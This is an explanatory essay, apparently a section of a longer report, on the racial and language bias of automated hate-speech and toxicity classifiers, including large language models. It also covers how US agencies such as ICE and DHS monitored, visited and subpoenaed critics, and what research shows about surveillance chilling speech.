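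A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of the African American English tweets and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. That collection came from a search for terms in a hate speech dictionary, and the figures imply that at most one in eight of the African American English tweets in the test had any label other than "offensive". A program that called almost all of them offensive would therefore look accurate, even though its errors fell on the few people whose tweets were inoffensive.

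Some of the bias began with the labelers. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers, about three-quarters of them white, to rate 1,351 tweets. When the workers were told nothing about dialect, they said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend somebody. When the instructions pointed out the dialect, the share fell to 33.1%. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in that dialect as racist, and that the raters' own race made no difference.

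Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and found a racial gap in every case. One classifier labeled as offensive 17% of tweets in language associated with Black users and 6.5% of those in language associated with white users. This is weaker evidence of wrongful flagging than a false positive rate would be, because the two groups may have sworn or insulted people at different rates. The researchers partly checked for that by comparing tweets that contained the same offensive word, and the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

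Large language models are more advanced than those classifiers but show the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model judged 20 short messages in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Eighteen models labeled the African American English version toxic more often, by nine percentage points on average. All 19 rated it angrier, by 15 points on average, though the difference was statistically significant in only nine.

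A typically Black name had a much smaller effect than dialect. Eighteen models rated people with such names as more aggressive, but only by about one point. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected bias that auditors can easily see but have mostly left dialect bias alone. The test used only twenty messages, the research team added the dialect features by rule, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the dialect gap appeared in models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China, so switching vendors probably wouldn't remove it.

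Some monitoring products, such as Fivecast ONYX, chart anger, so errors in detecting it matter. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion detectors falsely detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in African American English tweets than in general American English ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, missed real joy at least 3.5 times as often in the African American English tweets. These errors could make a cheerful person who writes in African American English appear increasingly angry on such a chart.

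### How the model reads words

Models can also rely on the wrong features of a text. Twitch, a live-streaming platform, offers streamers AutoMod, a filter for abusive chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it by having bots send more than 107,000 comments from four research collections to private streams. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments and blocked about 16% of the harmless ones.

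Swearing explains much of this pattern. Shukla and colleagues examined the collection with the most false positives, whose writers had set out to fool hate speech detectors. Nearly 73% of the harmless comments AutoMod blocked there contained profanity, while about 90% of the hateful comments it missed contained none. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 of the missed comments, AutoMod blocked all of them.

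Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when the speaker clearly means to empower people. To test whether its AutoMod filter follows this rule, researchers picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in harmless educational or encouraging sentences. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The rate in ordinary chat would be far lower, because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity, but people who discuss their own group's mistreatment often use such words.

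Shukla and colleagues found that language models given Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod. Models can still confuse an attack with a reply to it, because the reply often repeats the attacker's words and tone. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) studied this in British politics, using widely shared tweets from 2022 about women in Parliament, mostly from the days around controversies. One controversy was over a newspaper story alleging that Angela Rayner, a Labour politician, had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract the prime minister. Human labelers marked 112 of the 1,343 tweets as sexist, 108 as anti-sexist and the rest as neither.

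Five small open models then classified the tweets, each with four versions of the instructions. The best F1 score, averaged equally over the three categories, was about 54%. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100%. The models labelled too many tweets sexist, especially about the Rayner story, and Dutta and Banducci report that the models often mislabelled opposition to sexism as sexism. One tweet accused Conservatives of having "resorted to misogynist slurs" because they feared a female politician, and a model labelled it sexist. A model also made the opposite error, labelling a sneer that a woman was "the right gender" as anti-sexist. Longer instructions and worked examples did not reliably help.

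The labeling rule probably made the models look worse than they were. When three people disagreed about a tweet, the researchers kept the least common answer, so a model that agreed with two of the three could still be marked wrong. This doesn't explain why the models confused sexist tweets with anti-sexist ones, because no tweet had both a sexist and an anti-sexist vote.

Dutta and Banducci also conclude that the models were overconfident, with equal confidence in their right and wrong answers. This would matter to an analyst who trusts high scores, but the evidence is weak. One of their measures was almost exactly 5 for nearly every model and category, largely because their formula added a constant of 5. Another measure, perplexity, rose when a model's answers varied, so it gave some indication of uncertainty.

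A larger test also found that automated systems mistake replies to hate speech for hate speech. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on standard hate speech tests in 11 languages. A small model that companies use to screen chatbot requests flagged about 65% of the posts that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it.

### Languages the model reads badly

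Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked hateful posts above harmless ones, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Larger models widened the gap between languages. The average score rose from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the 11 languages, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi written with Latin letters. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure.

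Counting only false flags can hide such a failure. The small model wrongly flagged 23% of harmless posts in the Hindi test, its lowest rate in any language, but it also missed 72% of the hateful ones. These results call for caution because two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds competing safety systems, and the larger models were designed to screen chatbot requests rather than hate speech.

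Moderation of Arabic posts has already caused problems on a large scale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned BSR (2022), a business and human rights consultancy, to review how it handled posts during the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021. The Lebanese digital rights group SMEX quotes BSR's finding that Meta's systems proactively detected potential violations at significantly higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. Detection rates alone don't prove bias, because posts in one language may contain more violations, but BSR found that all three sources of unequal error were present.

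Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*, and BSR linked this to Meta's rules on foreign terrorist organizations. The Arabic classifier probably made more mistakes on the Palestinian dialect. It had also learned from reviewers who didn't know the language and culture well enough to judge the posts, and The Intercept (2022) reported that some posts may never have reached a reviewer who understood the dialect. Users whose posts Meta wrongly removed received "false" strikes, which made their accounts less visible. Meta also took too little action against content inciting violence toward Palestinians. BSR found no hard evidence of intentional bias. Meta promised to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, according to Sissons's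 *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact* (2022).

Meta's errors at worst lose people posts and followers, but when police rely on the same kind of software, an error can lead to an arrest. In October 2017 a Palestinian man who worked in Beitar Ilit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and later released him. The police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and the release, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, and the other details come from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The bulldozer may have made the mistranslated caption look like a planned attack.

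Haaretz also reported, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Agencies often defend automated tools by saying that a person reviews every flag, but the people who reviewed this post read a machine translation of it.

### Equal precision, unequal mistakes

Harmless people in one group can face far more false flags than those in another, even when a flag is equally likely to be right whoever wrote the post. A vendor might still claim on that basis that its tool treats every group alike. The table below shows three invented neighborhoods that each produce a million posts.

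| Neighborhood | Real threats | Threats flagged | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 20 | 6 | 30% | 24 | 20% |
| Eastside | 80 | 24 | 30% | 96 | 20% |
| Southside | 20 | 18 | 90% | 72 | 20% |

In every neighborhood, four harmless posts are flagged for every real threat. Eastside has four times as many threats as Northside, so a harmless post there is four times as likely to be flagged. Southside has no more threats than Northside, but police search its posts with a longer list of words, which catches three times as many threats and three times as many harmless posts.

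Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives the general relationship:

false positive rate = recall × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

If a tool has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ, unless it makes no false flags. An agency therefore has to choose which measure to equalize. Equal precision suits analysts, who want a flag to be equally reliable everywhere, but a harmless resident of Eastside cares more about the chance of being flagged at all.

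The base rates may also be wrong. Police confirm threats only where they look, so a neighborhood they search heavily will seem more dangerous in their records. If Eastside's 80 threats include many angry posts that officers wrongly recorded as threats, true precision there is below 20%, and an audit that compares groups using police records would miss the error.

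## What happens to critics and protesters who are flagged?

Most people wrongly flagged by an agency never find out. The known cases come from leaked documents, lawsuits and people angry enough to call a reporter, so they probably lean toward the worst outcomes. But they do show who decided what, and in nearly all of them a person made the key decision, sometimes after software had found the post.

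### Opponents of data centers in Philadelphia

In early December 2025, analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, warned in a bulletin that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centers near Philadelphia. The analysts marked it for official use only and sent it to other police agencies through the fusion centers' national network. Sledge and Biddle made it public in The Intercept six months later.

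The analysts worked from news articles, one journal article and DHS reports on public posts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). Some of what they found was worrying. People on a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites had written about burning data centers down or visiting them with explosives. Commenters under a Facebook meme had discussed an Amazon data center planned near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target".

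Other items were much weaker evidence of a threat. A post on the blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and urged readers to attack. It named no target and was illustrated with a cartoon of an old computer stuck with arrows. Users of an online image board had suggested using magnets and an electromagnetic pulse weapon, which is common in science fiction films.

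The analysts conceded "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers in the area and rated their confidence as medium. Their indicators of an increased threat were small acts of vandalism, "more disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills".

Such indicators are weak evidence of a threat. The Intercept cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having data centers as neighbors. Even if every future attacker opposed them too, learning that a man holds this opinion would multiply the odds that he is an attacker by at most 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. In the earlier example of rare threats, a flag from the better software multiplied the odds by 18,000 and was still wrong 98 times in 100. Fewer people complain publicly about their electricity bills than tell a pollster they oppose data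 centers, so a complaint may be slightly stronger evidence, but it is still far too weak to justify police interest.

The analysts were right that somebody might turn violent. Four months later, a gunman fired into the home of the Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center. But an officer working from the Philadelphia list would have had to pick the gunman out from everyone who had criticized the project. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as criminal. That may be what the analysts intended, but a police chief two counties away will still read that boycotts and complaints about bills point toward extremist violence.

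No arrests or visits resulting from the bulletin have been reported, and neither news account describes a program that scored the posts. People seem to have chosen the examples and the indicators, and they made the category too broad. Officials elsewhere have made the same error. According to Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes*, WIRED obtained reports about "anti-tech extremists" written by the FBI, DHS and other fusion centers. Pennsylvania has made this mistake before. In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling.

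### Critics of ICE

ICE's critics have faced more direct consequences. The agency's Office of Professional Responsibility runs the monitoring contract. Amivero won it in September 2025 and passed the work to the consulting firm Guidehouse, according to Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*, which quotes an August 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. Contractors write daily reports and compile dossiers on people they flag. In December the Christian Science Monitor and an investigations lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published ICE documents that describe the aim as monitoring "all social media activities" in real time.

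According to YAC News's summary of ICE's own privacy assessment, every tool that OPR uses runs searches built on threat-based keywords. But these searches would return many harmless posts, and the contract also calls for daily summaries of negative references to ICE. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, argued in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* that ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to go after people who say things it doesn't like.

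When a flagged account is anonymous, DHS often asks the company that hosts it for the owner's name, usually starting with an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. DHS has sent hundreds of these to technology companies. The Journal reported that 11 of the Reddit accounts DHS asked about had posted "content critical of federal actions". Reddit decided that the First Amendment protected all 11 and objected, and DHS withdrew the requests.

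The owner of an Instagram account that tracked ICE activity went to court to stop Meta from giving their identity to DHS. According to *Instagram ICE critic wins fight to stay anonymous as DHS backs down*, DHS argued that publishing pictures of agents' faces, license plates and weapons amounted to threatening them. DHS had based its demands on a customs law meant for investigating goods that cross the border. It dropped the demands on January 16, 2026.

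In Truthout's *More Details Emerge of Trump's Secret Use of ICE*, Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who represents several of these users, says the government withdraws whenever a lawyer appears so that no judge can rule against it. Another possible reason is that officials come to see the cases as weak. In at least one case, they kept going. When a Reddit user challenged an administrative demand, ICE switched to a grand jury, a secret panel that prosecutors use to gather evidence of crimes. Grand jury subpoenas are harder to resist.

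The Journal found ten people who had fought either kind of subpoena. Judges had upheld four grand jury subpoenas, DHS had abandoned three cases, and three were pending. Prosecutors had charged nobody in these cases. These ten people, who hired lawyers, are not a fair sample of everyone DHS has tried to identify. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026) also notes that prosecutors have won convictions over posts that were real threats. But lawyers told the Journal that most of the people DHS unmasks never face charges.

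#### The visits

On January 26, 2026, two days after federal agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, who had been observing them, David Streever emailed criticism to Todd Lyons, then the acting director of ICE. Streever, an author and journalist in Rochester, New York, used his real name. In the email, which appears in his lawsuit, *Streever v. Mullin* (2026), he compared Lyons to Reinhard Heydrich, a Nazi police chief who helped plan the Holocaust, and predicted that even Trump would abandon him. "You will torment yourself until your last day on Earth," he wrote.

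People, rather than a word filter, read the email, though a filter might well score "butcher", "execution" and "last day on Earth" as threatening. Brent Goodwin, an ICE official, told the court that somebody had forwarded the email to OPR because it had "potential threatening undertones". OPR had no information about Streever and decided to investigate him.

Five months later, on June 23, two agents came to Streever's house and found only his wife, an Episcopal priest. She told them that he was in Europe with their seven-year-old daughter. *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (Joffe-Block, 2026) draws on Goodwin's account for what came next. The agents had traveled more than 330 miles from Jersey City. They tracked Streever's return flight to confront him at Kennedy airport, and when he got through without being stopped, they obtained the name of the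 hotel he had given to border officials. An agent went there, and Streever's lawyers allege that a clerk woke him to tell him so. On June 30, after two news organizations had begun asking about the case, an agent reported that her office had "exhausted all investigative leads" and closed it.

The agents had left a form for Streever to sign. It was headed "WARNING NOTICE" and had a statement in capitals that he might be violating federal law. He refused to sign.

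On the same day, the same two agents had visited a polling place in Syracuse during New York's primary elections to find Paigelynn Gonyea, who was working there. They accused her of threatening an ICE officer on Instagram, according to NPR's *Months after he sent a harsh email to ICE, agents tracked him* (2026). The post was about Jonathan Ross, the agent who had shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis that January. Gonyea told WIRED that the only post she could find credited a Minnesota newspaper with identifying Ross and called for his indictment, Cushing and Masnick report on Techdirt. The agents asked her to delete the post and sign a notice, and she refused.

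DHS later alleged that Gonyea had posted Ross's home address, which she denies. The allegation matters because publishing his address amid widespread anger could help someone attack him, while his name was already in the newspapers. DHS has not released its evidence. Maxwell reports that Gonyea has filed a records request for it and has not been charged.

A third person was visited after he emailed an ICE lawyer. He had read in The Washington Post that the lawyer was trying to deport a father of two to Afghanistan, where the father expected the Taliban to kill him. The email urged the lawyer not to "play Russian roulette" with the father's life and to use common sense and decency. Five hours later, Google told the sender that DHS had subpoenaed his account information. About two weeks after that, two DHS agents and a police officer came to his home and questioned him about his opinions. DHS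 withdrew the subpoena once he challenged it. It isn't clear whether a program or a person flagged his email, but anyone who reviewed it before the subpoena had less than five hours to do so.

#### The government's defense

DHS denies that it wants to suppress criticism and says it investigates only credible threats. It cites an 8,000% increase in death threats against its officers and a 1,300% increase in assaults since Trump returned to office. After the December investigation, it also denied conducting mass surveillance and said it uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties. Officers have received real threats, and gunfire has hit an ICE office. But DHS refused to give reporters the annual count of death threats, so the 8,000% increase could be a rise from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100.

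In Streever's case, the government's lawyers told the judge that visits with warnings about federal law are a "critical tool" for preventing violence and do not breach the First Amendment. They did not argue that his email was a threat they could prosecute, or that he had written anything else of concern.

Threat assessment research supports part of this argument. Fein and Vossekuil found that people who attack public figures do not usually threaten them first, so an investigator who speaks only to people who make explicit threats will miss dangerous ones. An interview can be a sensible way to learn whether an angry writer has a weapon or a plan. But an investigator who believed Streever might be dangerous would hardly have waited five months. The form also did nothing to establish whether he was dangerous. It contained an instruction to stop what he was doing and a request for his signature.

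No one outside the government can say how often these investigations find a real threat. An ICE official told a court in April that between January 2025 and March 2026 the agency's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) had looked into 131 cases of threats and doxing (publishing someone's personal details). WIRED could not establish how many had led to criminal charges.

### Visa holders

Foreign students have more to lose than Streever did, because the government can cancel their permission to stay. In March 2025 the State Department started a program called "Catch and Revoke". Axios reported that it would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas, the Palestinian group that the United States lists as a terrorist organization. The search had some legal basis, because federal law already bars people who endorse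 terrorism from getting visas.

Officials soon broadened the vetting. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions Challenge Alleged Government Surveillance Program Targeting Noncitizens* lists the orders by date. On March 25, the State Department told consular officers to check the social media of every student visa applicant for links to terrorism. On September 11, the day after Charlie Kirk's murder, it told them to take "appropriate action" over what foreigners wrote about the killing. By December, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, officers were also vetting the online presence of people applying to work in certain specialized jobs.

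USCIS announced that it would check what noncitizens post for "antisemitic activity" and "anti-Americanism". The Brennan Center notes that USCIS gave no concrete definition of either term, and that it later told officers to treat such views as "an overwhelmingly negative factor" when they have discretion over a case. If a language model does the screening, the people who write its instructions decide in practice what counts as anti-Americanism.

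The public knows little about how much the software has decided. EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), written by lawyers for three unions suing the department, alleges that a program uses "AI and other automated technologies" to find and punish people for their views. The State Department does not appear to have published a count of flags, errors or decisions that officers overruled.

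The best evidence so far points to a cruder method than automated classification. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, Peter Hatch, an ICE intelligence official, testified that his staff had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names and written reports on some of them. Many or even most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators publish profiles of people they consider hostile to Israel. If Hatch's description is right, a private group first selected many of the names using its own political criteria, which measuring a classifier's accuracy would not reveal.

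Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, had a profile on the site. She had co-written an opinion article in the student newspaper that criticized the university's response to demands about the war in Gaza. The State Department revoked her visa, and on March 25, 2025, masked agents arrested her on the street near her home. She spent about six weeks in detention, mostly in Louisiana, before a federal judge ordered her release. She had not threatened anyone, and the government did not charge her with a crime.

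Supporters of the program argue that a visa decision differs from a criminal case and that the government may be selective about whom it admits. The State Department agrees, and its website has described every visa decision as a matter of national security, according to CALÓ News. Emily Tucker, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University, told the outlet that the government faces the fewest checks in national security and immigration. The people most exposed to a false flag therefore have the least ability to get it corrected.

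### Protesters and journalists

Companies that sell monitoring tools have also labeled protesters. ZeroFox, whose software ICE told its staff about in August 2026, used its technology to identify and categorize activists during the 2015 unrest in Baltimore, after Freddie Gray died of injuries suffered in police custody. The FBI later hired ZeroFox, which, according to a headline in The Intercept, had labeled Black Lives Matter organizers "threat actors".

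Agencies sometimes record people's opinions without flagging anyone as a threat. Jezebel's *Big Brother Is Watching Your Online Criticism of ICE Crackdowns* reports that a Louisiana fusion center compiled briefings on public feeling about immigration raids. Staff recorded that Reddit users were accusing agents of racial profiling in Hispanic neighborhoods and of straying from their stated mission of arresting criminals. Citizens are supposed to be able to make such complaints about government conduct. The center also tracked the tools that protesters used to foil immigration enforcement, which is closer to police business, though such a tool can be as simple as a phone app that warns of a raid.

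Journalism can also end up in intelligence reports without special software. Staff at the DHS intelligence office compiled the Portland reports on journalists that the office later withdrew.

### A joke about an airport

Court judgments document one British case in unusual detail. In January 2010, snow closed Robin Hood Airport in northern England. Paul Chambers, who was due to fly from there, joked on Twitter that the airport had a week and a bit to sort itself out, or he would be "blowing the airport sky high". A few days later, an off-duty airport manager searched Twitter for the airport's name and found the message.

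According to the High Court's judgment in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the manager told his superior, who judged the threat not credible, partly because Chambers had used his own name and had booked a flight. The superior still reported it to the airport police, as was normal practice even for such threats. They took no action themselves but told the local force, whose officers arrested Chambers at work. Magistrates convicted him of sending a menacing message, fined him £385 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs, and he lost his job.

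Chambers appealed twice, and the High Court quashed his conviction in July 2012, two and a half years after the joke. It ruled that a message is not menacing if it does not frighten the people likely to see it. The search had returned what the manager typed, and the first person responsible for assessing the threat had assessed it correctly. Chambers suffered because nobody who doubted the case had both the authority and the incentive to stop it.

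### What a false flag costs

A visit from agents frightens people and sometimes embarrasses them, since agents have come to workplaces as well as homes. Gonyea's colleagues and perhaps some voters could see who had come for her. Losing a visa is far worse because it can end a degree or a job. Citizens can lose smaller privileges. Two people with large Instagram followings told a reporter that they had lost Global Entry, which speeds up US border checks for approved travelers, after criticizing ICE. Connecticut Public (2026), which broadcast the report, cautions that the link is hard to prove. Agencies rarely have to explain such decisions, so people who suspect retaliation may never learn the reason.

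Users, rather than the companies, have often gone to court to block subpoenas, according to Tech Policy Press' *As Detainees Strike Across the US, Tech Helps Trump Hunt ICE Watchers*. Nonprofits have represented some of them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression took Streever's case, and the American Civil Liberties Union has defended several account owners. Someone who can't find such help in time has to choose between paying a lawyer and letting the company hand over their name.

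ICE may keep a person's file after closing the case. It does not notify people whose posts it collects, and according to its privacy assessment, they can avoid collection only by no longer posting or by limiting who can see their posts. The notice left for Streever ended by warning that ICE would take his receipt of it "into consideration" if he continued any of the criminal activities it described. A false flag could therefore count against him a second time, even though no court has found that he did anything wrong.

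Lyons told Congress in February 2026 that ICE had no database of protesters, and DHS has denied keeping one of domestic terrorists. NPR's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) describes a later letter from ICE to Congress that qualified the denial. Whatever ICE calls its files, information about people who broke no law can stay in them. An officer who searches for Streever in five years may find the investigation but not the reason it ended.

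These investigations also take up agents' time. At least two agents spent days on Streever, including a round trip of more than 660 miles to Rochester, and learned nothing they could not have learned by phone. Their office is also supposed to inspect detention centers and investigate misconduct by ICE employees, so time spent on critics' emails leaves less for both.

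## Does monitoring make people say less?

Monitoring may also affect people whom nobody flagged. Someone who reads about agents following Streever to his hotel might decide to keep an opinion private. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech because they fear being watched or punished.

### How a chilling effect would work

Suppose Marta, a coworker of Dana's and a permanent resident, also opposes the jail lease and has drafted an angry post about it. Before she posts, she has to guess whether anyone in government will read it. She also has to guess what the government punishes, and because USCIS has never clearly defined "anti-Americanism", she may avoid the subject altogether. Even if she knew the rules and was sure she had followed them, she might worry that software or a hurried analyst would misread her.

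A simple model treats her choice as a bet. She posts if

b > w × f × c

where b is what posting is worth to her, w is the chance she gives to someone watching, f is the chance that a watched post gets her into trouble, and c is the cost of that trouble. Say she values the post at $10, thinks there is an even chance that someone is watching, and puts the risk of trouble at one in a thousand. If trouble means losing her right to live in the country, which she values at $500,000, the expected cost is $250 and she deletes the draft. Dana, a citizen who risks perhaps $5,000 worth of fright and embarrassment, faces an expected cost of $2.50 and posts.

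These are Marta's guesses, so the software's true error rate affects her only if she knows and believes it. Her $10 doesn't include what the post is worth to its readers. Most people gain little from writing any one political post, so a small fear can be enough to stop them.

Computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues built the same kind of mathematical model for authoritarian states. In the model, as Nautilus describes it, people decide whether to speak by weighing the likelihood of getting caught against the severity of the punishment.

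*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compares the two main ways legal scholars have explained the effect. In 1978, Frederick Schauer stressed vague laws and the fear of prosecution. Daniel Solove argues that surveillance can inhibit even people who have no reason to expect prosecution, because they fear embarrassment or being labeled deviant. Solove's account fits better when the activity is plainly legal, such as reading an encyclopedia.

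### Why it is hard to measure

If Marta deletes a post before publishing it, software that copies every public post about the jail lease will miss it, and nobody can tell her silence from a lack of interest. Solove points out that if courts and researchers accept people's word that surveillance silenced them, anyone can claim it, but proving what they would otherwise have said is usually impossible. Schauer admitted that the assumptions about behavior behind the theory of chilling effects were "most likely unprovable".

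*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) examined political forums on Reddit. Opinions that people withhold can't be counted from their posts, so the study asked forum members which views they would be willing to share.

Secret monitoring also can't make people say less until they learn or suspect that it exists. Every study below therefore measures how people react to news, reminders or rumors of surveillance, not the effect of the surveillance itself.

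### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Because the news broke at a known time, researchers could compare behavior before and after it.

Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles were chosen using a list of keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19% after the June 2013 disclosures, from about 2.8 million to 2.2 million. Penney then fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at June 2013.

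| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Down more than 30% |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | Down just under 25% |
| The 30 that raters found most sensitive | Down about 26% |
| Articles on domestic security agencies | Down 7% to 19%, depending on the method; not statistically significant |
| Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges | Down 2%; not statistically significant |
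| All of English Wikipedia | Down 15% |

The last row matters most. If something other than Snowden's disclosures caused the 15% fall, and it affected the terrorism articles equally, only about ten points of their fall could be due to the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have led more people to read about terrorism in the spring, and their numbers would have dropped by summer anyway. The trend model also doesn't account for the time of year, though students probably read less of Wikipedia in June.

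Penney's evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one. With every article included, views resumed their slow rise after the initial fall. Without the Hamas article, the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. Penney had a good reason to exclude that article, since wars in Gaza had raised its views from a typical 72,000 a month to 1.2 million in July 2014. But the claim of a long-term decline depends on excluding it, and the surge in views also showed that many people will read about Hamas when they have a strong enough reason.

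*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google's public data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. The terms included DHS's monitoring keywords, and people rated how sensitive each one was. In the United States, searches for terms likely to interest the government, such as "dirty bomb", fell by about 5%, according to the Brennan Center. Priceonomics reports that Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches such as "escorts", which suggests that they were reacting to the government and not just becoming shy about using Google. Users in other countries did cut back on embarrassing searches.

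The 5% figure is probably closer to the truth than Penney's 25%, because it comes from many more terms. Both studies counted traffic from millions of anonymous users and could not follow individuals. They also measured reading and searching, which is indirect evidence about speech, though someone who is afraid to look up a subject is unlikely to write much about it.

In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, only 22% of US adults said they had changed their use of email, search engines, social media or other technology at least somewhat since Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. The share was 38% among those who had heard a lot about the surveillance. Some of these people may only have chosen a stronger password, so the figures don't measure how many people said less.

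### Experiments with reminders

An experiment can separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of other events by reminding a random half of the participants that the government may be watching. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University, published the best-known American example in 2016. About 255 people answered her online survey, and 121 of them saw a notice about government surveillance three times, according to Quartz. She then showed everyone a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes on ISIS and asked how likely they were to comment on it, like it, share it or post something similar.

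Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that the reminder's effect depended on whether people thought others agreed with them. Most of the sample supported or tolerated surveillance. Within that group, people reminded of it were less willing to speak when they thought they were in the minority and more willing when they thought they were in the majority. If that holds outside the survey, monitoring could make a debate more one-sided without reducing how much people say overall. But 255 people is a small sample to divide by both attitude to surveillance and opinion, and nobody posted anything.

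*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state whose government has forced citizens to install software that could decrypt their internet traffic. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people there in November 2023. One group read that the government could access information about their online activity, a second read that encryption protected their answers, and a third read neither. Karpa then asked all three groups about protest and the war in Ukraine, and let them choose "prefer not to answer".

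The reminder raised refusals on the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average. It had no effect on a harmless question about working long hours. Most of the increase came from the question about whether joining protests for political change is justified, which 28.6% refused to answer even without a reminder. Among people who followed foreign media, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know better which subjects are risky, though people who followed only domestic news may already have been so cautious that a reminder changed little.

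The promise of encryption had no measurable effect, which gives some reason to doubt that an agency could undo a chill by assuring people that it reads only real threats. But the respondents live under a government whose forces killed hundreds in the unrest of January 2022, so the 3.3-point effect there might be smaller in the United States. The effect on public argument might also be smaller, because giving up an argument is harder than refusing a pollster.

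In the experiment closest to AI monitoring, reminding people that AI might be monitoring them did not markedly change how much they interacted on Facebook, according to *Under AI Watch* (Ezzeddine and Bayerl, 2024). The 30 participants used their own accounts, were reminded throughout, and could choose to join, comment, share or post on pages about animals, British politics and crime in Yorkshire. Many were more willing to engage with the crime page than with the politics page, some because they had "nothing to hide" from the police. One worried more about what friends would think of a shared kitten post.

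This is weak evidence that AI monitoring is harmless. Everyone received the reminders, so there was no comparison group without them. A researcher also watched each participant's screen over a video call, which may have inhibited them more than any algorithm would. According to the text, 21 of the 30 participants worked in fields related to security, but the participant table implies that about eight did. The study is a reasonable pilot, and someone should repeat it with several hundred people and a control group.

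According to *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025), early studies in China suggested that censorship did not make people censor themselves much, though other work there has linked self-censorship to fear of surveillance. The two findings may be compatible, because having a post deleted is a smaller risk than having a police officer read it.

### Students and union members

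The recent American evidence concerns noncitizens, who risk the most. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that in spring 2025, after the government revoked the legal status or visas of more than 250 international students in Texas, other students there canceled trips home and deleted social media accounts.

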